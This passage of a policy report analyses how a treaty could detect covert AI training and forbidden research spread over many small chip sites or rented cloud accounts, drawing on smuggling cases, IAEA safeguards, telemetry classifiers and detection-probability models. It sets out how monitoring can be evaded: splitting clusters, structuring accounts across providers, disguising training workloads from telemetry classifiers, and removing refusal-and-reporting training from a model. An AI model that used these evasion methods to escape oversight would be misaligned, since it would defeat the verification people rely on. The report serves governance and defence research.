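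A count at known sites can also reveal that chips are missing. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 is a strong reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of these chips may have reached China. If they did leave, the count doesn't show whether they went to one large data centre or to 3,000 small sites.

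Manufacturers' own checks tend to depend on the size of an order. One broker's $120 million sale of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted. An installation visit only establishes where chips are on that day, so someone has to return to confirm that they have stayed.

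Public records can sometimes identify the final buyer, even when very few chips are involved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions had bought as part of larger contracts. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

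The average shipment was thus worth $268,000, which would buy about nine chips at the price the universities paid, fewer than one small site in the example would need. Trade and procurement records can therefore reveal purchases far too small to show up in satellite images, but they reveal only a tiny share of the trade. The 56 chips and the 50 shipments together come to roughly 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly.

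Much of this evidence exists because the people involved had no strong reason to hide. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, dealers advertise because they need customers, and universities publish their contracts. A covert programme under a treaty would have one buyer, who would want no publicity, so most of the evidence from dealers and public tenders would disappear. But the governments that signed the treaty could demand records that journalists never see. American enforcement has also been weak. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the responsible US agency spends each year enforcing export controls.

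CNAS recommends software that would let chip owners prove that their chips are not in China, and would make regular proof a condition of export. Under a treaty, a similar check would apply to each chip, regardless of how many were at one site. A chip that stopped responding would be counted as missing within days or weeks, and records would show who was responsible for it. Inspectors would still have to search for the chip, and Wasil and colleagues point out that the many chips already in use lack built-in tracking.

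### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar division between declared and secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't use their civilian nuclear material to build them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the agency's record.

Under the standard agreements, each state reports its nuclear material and its location. Inspectors visit those facilities, measure the material and compare the results with the state's reports. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect large removals from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small removals from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. As far as is publicly known, no state has tried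 to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards.

Iraq built secret nuclear facilities and nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, while inspectors continued to visit the sites it had declared. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the standard safeguards missed. A treaty that monitored every large data centre and little else would likewise invite countries to build secret facilities.

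Governments responded to the Iraqi case by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country. But the IAEA still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites. Baker concludes that it relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which draw on spies, satellites and trade data. Its evaluations can also be slow. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both sets of rules.

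The North Korean case shows that inspectors can use accounting to expose a false declaration without finding a secret plant. Soon after the country accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The discovery led to years of diplomacy, but North Korea eventually left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites resembles this kind of accounting, but chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Nuclear work leaves particles behind. Inspectors who sampled three suspected sites in Iran found traces of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. An office that held 16 chips last month contains no comparable trace. States rarely have a peaceful reason to operate a secret nuclear facility, whereas thousands of businesses have good reasons to own a few AI chips.

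This last difference is very important under the MIRI draft. An inspector who found a single site from the example would see 16 chips, the most an owner may keep without declaring them. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to show that the site was working with others or that its agents were doing forbidden research, whereas finding an undeclared enrichment plant is close to proof in itself.

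Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, while measurements of plutonium in a processing plant always have a margin of error. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that would need watching, so a treaty could also create very accurate records of chips made after it came into force.

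### Chip records and informants against small clusters

Baker and colleagues conclude that two kinds of verification, chain-of-custody checks and whistleblower programmes, could remain effective even if a developer split its work over relatively small clusters. A chain of custody is the record of who has held each chip, and where, from the factory to its destruction. They base their conclusion on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, but did not test it, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed when they published it in 2025. Their analysis concerns operations with thousands of chips, wherever those are, so it covers the example of 16,000 chips but not a single small group working alone.

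The case for checking custody rests on random sampling. Suppose that each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips had a registered location and that 16,000 were missing from theirs. If inspectors picked 2,900 serial numbers at random and looked for those chips, they would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The chance would be the same whether the missing chips were in one building or in 1,000.

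Existing records are too incomplete for this sampling to work. If about a million chips are unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, the same sample would contain about 140 chips with no known location. Two or three more from the covert programme would not stand out. Sampling would work much better for newly made chips, and the unregistered stock would gradually lose value as models outgrew its memory. Until then, this method would largely fail to detect a developer who already held enough old chips.

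Baker and colleagues also suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt from custody checks. If the exemption applied to each site, it could exclude all 1,000 sites in the example. To prevent this, inspectors would have to add up all the chips that one owner controls, as Baker and colleagues do when they define a large cluster. They would therefore need to know who really owns each group of chips. C4ADS found a network of owners behind Megaspeed but could link it to China only tentatively, even though Megaspeed was a single company with billions of dollars in recorded imports.

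Informants are useful because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Rewards can persuade some people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011, and CNAS infers that their information led to penalties of at least $7 billion. Those whistleblowers reported companies to a government that wanted the information, but someone in a state-run programme would have to report their own government to a foreign one, at much greater personal risk.

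Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a state could not easily prevent the employees from speaking. This works for the known staff of declared data centres. Technicians at secret sites would not be on any list, so inspectors would have to hear about them from somebody else.

The risk of exposure added by splitting the chips depends on how many people are involved and what each of them knows. If one technician could look after 20 sites, a programme with 1,000 sites would need 50 technicians, and each could expose only 2 per cent of it. A person who bought the chips or collected the results could expose nearly all of it, but one large site would need such people too. Using small sites therefore mostly adds potential informants who know the least, though a technician's report could still lead investigators to the suppliers and from there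 to the rest of the programme.

Baker and colleagues expect informants to become a less reliable safeguard as AI takes over research work. They suggest treaties could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A covert developer could remove that training from its copy of a model, but at least one person would have to do so and would know why.

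## Rented computing capacity: rules, provider records and workload tests

A developer that rents its chips doesn't have to smuggle, house or repair them. The chips can be in a large data centre that its owner has declared and inspectors have visited, where the provider's technicians maintain them without knowing what they run. A verifier has to learn who is using the chips, what for, and whether several customers are the same developer, because finding the building and counting the chips no longer helps.

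Each group's bill would look ordinary. At $2 per H100-hour, 16 chips cost about $280,000 a year, which a small start-up might spend. If the hypothetical programme of 16,000 chips rented 1,000 such groups, its spending of $280 million a year would be split across 1,000 accounts of that size.

### What a provider can see

A customer who rents chips installs its own software on the machines, including its own copy of a model. A customer who buys model output sends text to a model that another company runs, usually through an API, and pays by the token. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how providers of rented chips could help enforce AI rules, and treats hosted models as a separate kind of service.

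| | Rented chips | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | as far as the provider checks them | as far as the company checks them |
| Amount used | number and type of chips, chip-hours | tokens read and written |
| Network | volume of data, addresses contacted | the customer's connection to the service |
| Code, prompts and answers | hidden unless the provider looks inside the customer's machines | readable, within the limits of contract and law |

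Providers of rented chips already collect most of the information in the middle column for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think providers could use it to recognise large training runs and estimate how much computing each one used. Providers can't learn finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, unless they see the customer's code or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates billing records as ready for use, but points out that each provider's records cover only its own service and that chips companies run on their own premises aren't covered at all.

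A company that hosts a model can screen the text and refuse forbidden requests. Its customers also can't retrain the model beyond what the service offers. Research agents on a hosted model would still need chips for their experiments, so the developer would leave records with the model company and probably with a chip provider. The records are split further if a company rents chips and sells the output of a model running on them, because the chip provider knows that company, but only the company knows who is sending the prompts.

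### Compute structuring

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who breaks a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money came from a legal source. The banks send their reports to one office in the Treasury, which can connect deposits at different banks.

With rented chips, compute structuring means splitting a training run into parallel parts at several cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might detect it from how much data a group of chips exchanges and which addresses it communicates with, but they expect this to be hard unless providers share information. They also think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

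Data volume is a much weaker clue for research agents, because groups that exchange only findings need less than a megabit a second. The addresses that accounts connect to might still help if many accounts report to the same collector, but thousands of unrelated customers also share code libraries and storage services.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the lower limit in the MIRI draft, would equal about 2,800 H100-hours at the speed the drafters assume, or $5,600 worth of computing. Each of the 1,000 accounts would pass it in about a week, even if it only ran inference, but so would many legitimate businesses. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would equal 280,000 chip-hours, or two years' use by a group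 of 16 chips. Unless someone added up the accounts that belong to one owner, a low threshold would flag the covert accounts along with many legitimate ones, and a high threshold would miss them.

The comparison with banking is limited because a research ban, unlike the law on large cash transactions, isn't defined by an amount. An investigator who finds the parts of a split cash transaction can prove the case by adding them up. Adding up the 1,000 accounts would show that someone uses 16,000 chips and has tried to conceal it, which is good reason to investigate but doesn't establish what the chips were doing.

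### Customer checks and remote-access rules

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called on American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. According to Ansari, the order's reporting rules for large clusters applied above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s and six times the size of the example programme. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

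American export controls long treated renting out chips differently from selling them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

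The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted chips for foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies from certain countries, through an interim final rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers companies from Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and took effect on 19 November 2026.

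The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that gives

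990 × 16 = 15,840

so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads counts together, and access through an intermediary counts too. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns each customer directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

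A group of 16 H100s is about 2 per cent of the threshold, while 1,000 linked groups serving one company would total about 21 times the threshold. The rule therefore deals with compute structuring much like the MIRI draft does, by counting connected parts as a whole. It is less clear whether groups at separate providers count as linked when their agents exchange only findings. The exporter's duty also depends on what it knows, and a data centre operator that sees only its own customer may have nothing to pass on.

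The rule is narrow as a model for a research treaty. Whether it applies depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer's purpose matters only because commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. An American or European company could rent 16,000 chips for any kind of research and the rule would not apply.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS now maintains that its controls have covered this kind of renting since 2023, but it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control renting, according to WilmerHale. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of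 Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*).

A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Some measures elsewhere concern the data centre more than its customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, as Heim and colleagues note. A commercial data centre that rents out groups of 16 chips might well exceed that threshold, but its report would not identify its customers.

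### Telling training from inference

A provider can learn something about a workload from telemetry, the data that machines record about their own operation. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. In April 2026 he wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against users who disguise their work.

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published a test of this kind in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips always provide, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and data traffic in and out. A program reads them once a second without noticeably slowing the workload and without access to code, data or model weights. The classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, labels 30-second stretches as training or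 something else.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises, tested the classifier on them and retrained it with the results.

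| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% |
| Types of disguise the classifier had not seen before, on average | 95.2% |
| Unseen disguises for training on several chips | at least 99.6% |
| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's workings | 43–87% |

The classifier also worked on types of chip left out of its training. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth, and accuracy was above 99 per cent each time. They argue that physics favours the defender, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. However, the monitor has no measure of how much text a chip has processed, so it can't check that ratio directly and has to infer training from patterns in the readings.

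False alarms are a problem when violations are rare. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the work that was not training. Suppose 10,000 customers say they only run inference and ten of them are secretly training. At these rates, one check per customer would catch all or nearly all of the ten but also flag about 306 innocent customers. One provider could manage to ask the flagged customers for an explanation or watch them for longer, but doing this worldwide would be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the classifier to catch more violations or raise fewer false alarms.

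The tests used at most eight chips in one machine and about 117 chip-hours, less than a group of 16 chips uses in a working day. Commercial workloads are more varied, so their false-alarm rate could be quite different. Rahman also works at MIRI, whose draft agreement depends on telling training from inference. However, the team published the code and invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

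All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable for rented chips if the provider is honest, because the provider controls the machine and the customer controls only its own software. If the provider is cheating, inspectors would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before they leave the machine and proves that the monitoring software is unaltered. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether anyone can build that hardware.

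### Telling forbidden research from ordinary work

A perfect classifier would correctly label a group of chips running research agents as inference, which is legal under the MIRI draft. An agent designing a better training method uses a chip in much the same way as one writing payroll software. More detailed measurements help only a little. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Xu and colleagues that distinguished families of inference workload with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but the measurements made the chips 13 to 54 times slower. Even a provider that knew exactly which model a customer was running would not know what the customer had asked the model.

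The agents' experiments might be more revealing. A group of 16 H100s can finish a small training experiment within a day, so over a few weeks a provider could see inference alternating with many short training runs. But the draft permits runs this small, and a university group or a company adapting small models to its own products would produce a similar pattern. It could help investigators decide which customers to question first, but it would be weak evidence of a violation.

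Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask customers to explain their use and then make spot checks, as banks do with suspicious payments. A customer who gives a false explanation at least creates a record that investigators can compare with other evidence. Testing the explanation requires examining code, prompts or results, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the work is allowed. For example, a faster routine for multiplying matrices can serve a weather forecast or a forbidden training method, and the code may be identical.

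According to MIRI's summary of Scher's paper, the automated reviews he examines could keep the material private and involve a person only when necessary. They would require substantial but probably manageable computing power. Models read at least three times as fast as they write in the LMSYS tests, so a reviewer using the same model as the agents could read everything they wrote with about a third as many chips. It would need more chips to also read the files and papers the agents had consulted. A smaller reviewing model would need fewer chips but would probably be worse at judging what counts as forbidden research.

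A reviewer also has to know that the text is complete and genuine. MIRI's summary describes two methods that could help:

- A device on every cable into a facility records short fingerprints of all the data that passes. Auditors can later ask the owner to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match.
- If the operator has recorded enough about its hardware and software, an auditor can rerun a model on the same input and get exactly the same output, even on different hardware.

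The two methods could make it much harder for a customer to show reviewers one set of prompts while running another. Both need the facility's cooperation, and reviewers would still need access to the customer's text. Providers of rented chips generally don't have that access, and customers with trade secrets or medical records would have good reasons to refuse it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing it. Proving that a file contains no forbidden research is harder than proving how large a training run was, because someone must first define forbidden research precisely enough for a program to check.

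### Pooling records across providers

If the 1,000 accounts were spread evenly over 20 providers, each provider would have 50 customers renting 16 chips apiece and no obvious reason to connect them. A central office that received the name of each customer's ultimate owner and the number of chip-hours used could add up the accounts and find one owner with 16,000 chips, without seeing any prompts or code. This would fail if the ownership records were false, and they can be hard to check, as C4ADS found when it tried to trace the owners of Megaspeed. Shared payment sources, staff or network addresses might connect accounts that ownership records do not, but using them would require collecting far more information about every customer.

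To limit this intrusion, Heim and colleagues propose exempting most customers from oversight and concentrating on those whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An account of $280,000 a year is far below that level, but the programme as a whole is well within it. Catching the programme would require providers to submit at least basic records for small customers too, and the central office to add up each owner's accounts before applying the exemption.

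Even basic records are commercially sensitive. A rise in a company's chip-hours can reveal that it is preparing a new model, and several of the largest cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI themselves and compete with their customers. Providers would therefore need to report to an independent office rather than to one another. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators general usage data on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. That arrangement is easier within one country than under an agreement between the United States and China, where each side might fear that the other would use the records to study its companies. The two might therefore exchange only the totals for owners above a set size. Each government would then have to trust the other to add up the accounts honestly, or both would have to let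 inspectors audit a sample.

A limited pool of owners' names, locations and chip-hours would probably be justified, because without it no single provider can discover that many small customers are connected. The case for pooling the content of customers' work is much weaker, because doing so would expose every customer's work and the test meant to identify forbidden research remains unproven.

Providers outside the agreement would contribute nothing to the pool. Heim and colleagues consider broad international participation essential, since customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. They also warn that oversight could make American providers less attractive to foreign buyers, especially governments. One way to put pressure on outsiders is to make customer records a condition for receiving new chips, as the BIS rule does. A treaty whose members controlled chip production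 could set the same condition for every data centre that wanted to buy from them. This would have little effect on a provider that already had enough chips, and none on a government willing to run the covert programme in its own data centres.

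## Models of detection and what they imply for thresholds

A 16-chip site in an ordinary building would probably escape notice in any given year, but a programme with 1,000 such sites has to escape notice at every one, which is less likely. How much less likely depends on the chance of finding a single site, what the sites have in common, and whether inspectors who find one can show that it belongs to a larger programme.

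### The chance of finding at least one site

Suppose inspectors find each site with probability p in a year, and finding one site makes it neither more nor less likely that they find another. They miss a given site with probability 1 − p and miss all n sites with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of finding a given site in a year (p) | At least one of 1,000 sites in a year | At least one of 1,000 in five years | Programme size that gives a 90% chance of finding at least one site in a year |
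|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% | 23,025 sites (368,000 H100-equivalents) |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% | 2,302 sites (37,000 H100-equivalents) |
| 0.5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 460 sites (7,400 H100-equivalents) |

The right-hand column gives the detection threshold for a programme made up entirely of 16-chip sites. It falls about tenfold whenever p rises tenfold.

Nobody has measured p for small AI sites. With random inspections alone, it would be very low. If a country had 100,000 lawful premises that looked like the example's sites from outside, and inspectors spent all 20 of the MIRI draft's yearly challenge inspections on premises chosen at random, p would be about 0.02 per cent. The inspectors would have an 18 per cent chance of reaching at least one covert site. Tips and purchase records would raise p, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

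Time matters as much as the number of sites, since 1,000 sites running for two years carry the same risk as 2,000 sites running for one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how long a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. If a run takes too long, a later one with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it, so the longest sensible duration is

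T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed all three, Rahman puts it at 740 days. With p at 0.1 per cent, inspectors would find at least one of 1,000 sites 31 per cent of the time in the shorter period and 87 per cent of the time in the longer one. A developer who feared discovery could stop sooner. Research agents have no natural stopping point, however, and a programme that relied on them for years would remain exposed throughout.

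### When splitting lowers the risk

Splitting makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. Let p(s) be the yearly chance of finding a site with s chips. A programme of 16,000 chips has 16,000/s sites, so the expected number of sites found in a year is

(16,000/s) × p(s)

The effect of splitting a fixed number of chips across more sites depends on p(s)/s, the risk per chip, where p(s) is the chance that inspectors find a site with s chips. If doubling a site's size quadruples the chance of finding it, cutting every site in half halves the expected number of discoveries. If doubling the size only doubles the chance, splitting doesn't change the expected number. If inspectors are equally likely to find a site of any size, cutting every site in half doubles it. Splitting therefore lowers the expected number of discoveries when the risk per site rises more than proportionally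 with its size, and raises it when each site adds a fixed risk.

Satellite images and power monitoring are in the first group, because their chance of detecting a site rises steeply with its size. Random checks of registered serial numbers depend only on the total number of chips. The fixed risks come from things every site needs, such as a landlord, a delivery and someone to make repairs. Rahman cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 16,000 chips running all year would have around 2,800 failures, nearly three per site. A technician could fix some remotely, but others would require a visit.

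Even a small fixed risk of detection at each site, whatever its size, can cancel out the advantage of splitting. Suppose inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single site of 16,000 chips in a year purely because of its size, and that risk grows with the square of the size. Splitting the chips across 1,000 sites would cut the total risk to about 0.2 per cent. But adding a fixed risk of 0.23 per cent per site would bring the total back to 90 per cent. If inspectors had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the single site, a fixed risk of 0.07 per cent per site would cancel out the advantage.

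On these numbers, a verifier would gain more from raising the fixed risk of detection at each site than from improving satellite images. Making the images ten times as effective would raise the size-related part of the risk from 0.2 to about 2 per cent. Raising the fixed risk at each site from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, perhaps through better rewards for informants, would raise the total from 10 to 63 per cent.

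### Sites that share a weakness

The formula assumes that detection at one site is independent of detection at another. The sites of a real programme would share technicians, suppliers and cover stories, so the assumption is wrong, and the error can be large.

In the earlier example, 50 technicians each looked after 20 sites. If each technician has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the programme in a year, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent. The correct n in the formula is 50, the number of technicians, because one technician's report exposes 20 sites together. Each site also has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, but using n = 1,000 would count each technician 20 times and make discovery look virtually certain.

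Uncertainty about a detection method has a similar effect. Suppose a new method has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, it finds each site with probability 1 per cent a year; otherwise it never finds any. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sites in a year is only about 10 per cent, rather than 63. Searching for more years adds little to that chance. If inspectors have missed every site for four years, the most likely explanation is that the method doesn't work on this programme, and they will probably miss every site in the fifth year too. The five-year column in the table therefore overstates the inspectors' chances.

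In both examples the average number of sites found stays the same, so discoveries are rarer but expose more sites at once. Exposing several sites at once helps an investigator who has to prove a connection.

Some people and records can expose the programme as a whole, however many sites it has. If the yearly chance of such an exposure is q, the chance that inspectors find something becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

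With q at 20 per cent and p at 0.01 per cent, this is 28 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the buyer, the collector of results or the payment trail, and moving the same chips into more buildings doesn't remove that part.

### From one site to the whole programme

Finding one site may achieve very little, because the example programme loses only 0.1 per cent of its chips and the site may look lawful. Rahman writes that a regulator who found one site might be unable to prove that it was part of a distributed training operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarises the same research, acknowledges that the owner could deny doing anything forbidden.

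If inspectors can establish the connection at only a fraction r of the sites they find, the chance of exposing the programme falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^n. With p at 0.1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, that chance is 10 per cent. It would be the same if inspectors could prove every case but found sites only a tenth as often. Better evidence at each site can therefore help inspectors as much as finding more sites.

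The weight of that evidence depends on how many innocent owners have similar equipment. In the country with 100,000 lawful premises and 1,000 covert ones, a randomly chosen premises has about a 1 per cent chance of being covert. If an inspector finds a pattern of short training experiments there that is 20 times as common at covert sites as at lawful ones, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. That would justify more questions but not an accusation against a government.

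Finding two sites with the same hidden owner, or with unexplained links to the same outside computer, would be far more persuasive. Inspectors would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least two of the 1,000 sites in a year if p is 0.1 per cent, and a 96 per cent chance if p is 0.5 per cent.

Rahman is fairly optimistic about what happens next, because physically inspecting one site can yield evidence about the others. He recommends inspecting all suspected sites together, since newer training methods keep working when individual sites drop out. Research agents depend on one another even less than training sites do, so closing their sites one at a time would slow the research only in proportion to the chips lost and would warn the developer.

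### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Robi Rahman, who also co-wrote the telemetry test of hidden training, built a simulator for MIRI that models training across small sites. Its results suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed limits on training while keeping every site below the registration thresholds.

The simulator combines several efficiency losses, which Rahman estimated from published experiments. Most of those experiments used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 groups of chips, and he extrapolates to up to 250 times as many groups. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that all sites finish their work at the same time. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures at the largest scales very uncertain.

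Rahman then rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
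| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |

The ratings are Rahman's judgements, supported by arguments and some simulated costs, not measured detection rates. He gives no measure a high rating against a state. He also recommends ordinary intelligence work but does not rate it. He argues that purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars should be easy to detect when a private organisation makes them in a market economy.

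His study concerns training, so the ratings need some adjustment for research agents. Bandwidth caps are rated well against companies because slow connections make distributed training much more expensive. But agents that exchange findings need less than a megabit a second, so a cap low enough to stop them would cut off everyone else too. Traffic monitoring already has the lowest rating because the traffic is encrypted and its volume is ordinary, and agents would produce even less traffic.

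The case for a registry is a little weaker with agents. Rahman argues that spreading out a training run wastes computing, so the developer has to obtain more chips, which a registry could detect. Agents at small sites also produce less, but a developer that cared about how much it could learn from its experiments might accept that loss rather than buy more chips.

Two proposed chip features, neither of which exists on current chips, differ in the same way. One would let chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group, which would obstruct distributed training but have little effect on agents at separate sites. The other, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless an authority renewed its licence, which would stop both training and agents.

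Whistleblowers are as useful for detecting forbidden research by agents as for detecting forbidden training, because both need people to set up and maintain the sites. Rahman proposes copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. He notes that the US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, to reward reports of illegal chip exports, and he wants a similar programme for forbidden training. A programme for forbidden research could use the same reporting channels but would need a clearer definition of what people should report.

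MIRI argues that if technicians visited tens of thousands of sites, a developer could never be sure that none of them would talk. The running example has only 1,000 sites and perhaps 50 technicians. Its developer could not be sure either, but would have a much better chance of keeping the technicians quiet for a year or two.

### A limit on memory

Rahman's most specific proposal is to change the MIRI draft's definition of a covered cluster, which measures size by computing speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can stay below the threshold and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The extra memory allows each site to train a larger model.

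The amended definition would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. Exceeding either limit would require registration. The rest of the definition, including the clause on chips "networked to perform workloads together", would stay the same.

In the simulations, the change reduces the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. The developer then has to either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split each copy across several sites. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more and the developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In a summary published before the full study, MIRI wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost, so the cost estimate is less settled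 than the estimate of the number of sites.

The additional sites matter more for detection than the money does. Suppose p, the chance that inspectors find a given site in a year, is 0.1 per cent. If a training run would otherwise need 100 sites, inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. With 500 sites, the chance is 39 per cent.

The limit would constrain research agents much less, because running a model takes far less memory than training it. A site with 16 H100s would be just within the limit and could still run the trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations. The limit would, however, stop a site from running larger models on hardware with more memory but no more speed. For example, an unregistered site could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro only in compressed form. The limit would also reduce the number of agents a site could serve when they work with long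 texts. These constraints will tighten if the best models keep growing and loosen if developers find better ways to compress them.

Rahman expects the limit to cause little trouble for lawful owners. He says that research workstations with four to eight chips, standard servers with 640 GB, rented machines for inference and film-rendering farms would all stay well below it. That holds for servers of the H100's generation, but a new server with eight 288 GB chips has 2,304 GB, which could put its owner over the limit. In many cases the existing threshold would already cover such a server, since eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents. Rahman also writes at one point that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would need registration. This contradicts the proposed limit and would have to be resolved before anyone could count the affected owners.

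### How many chips a state could divert

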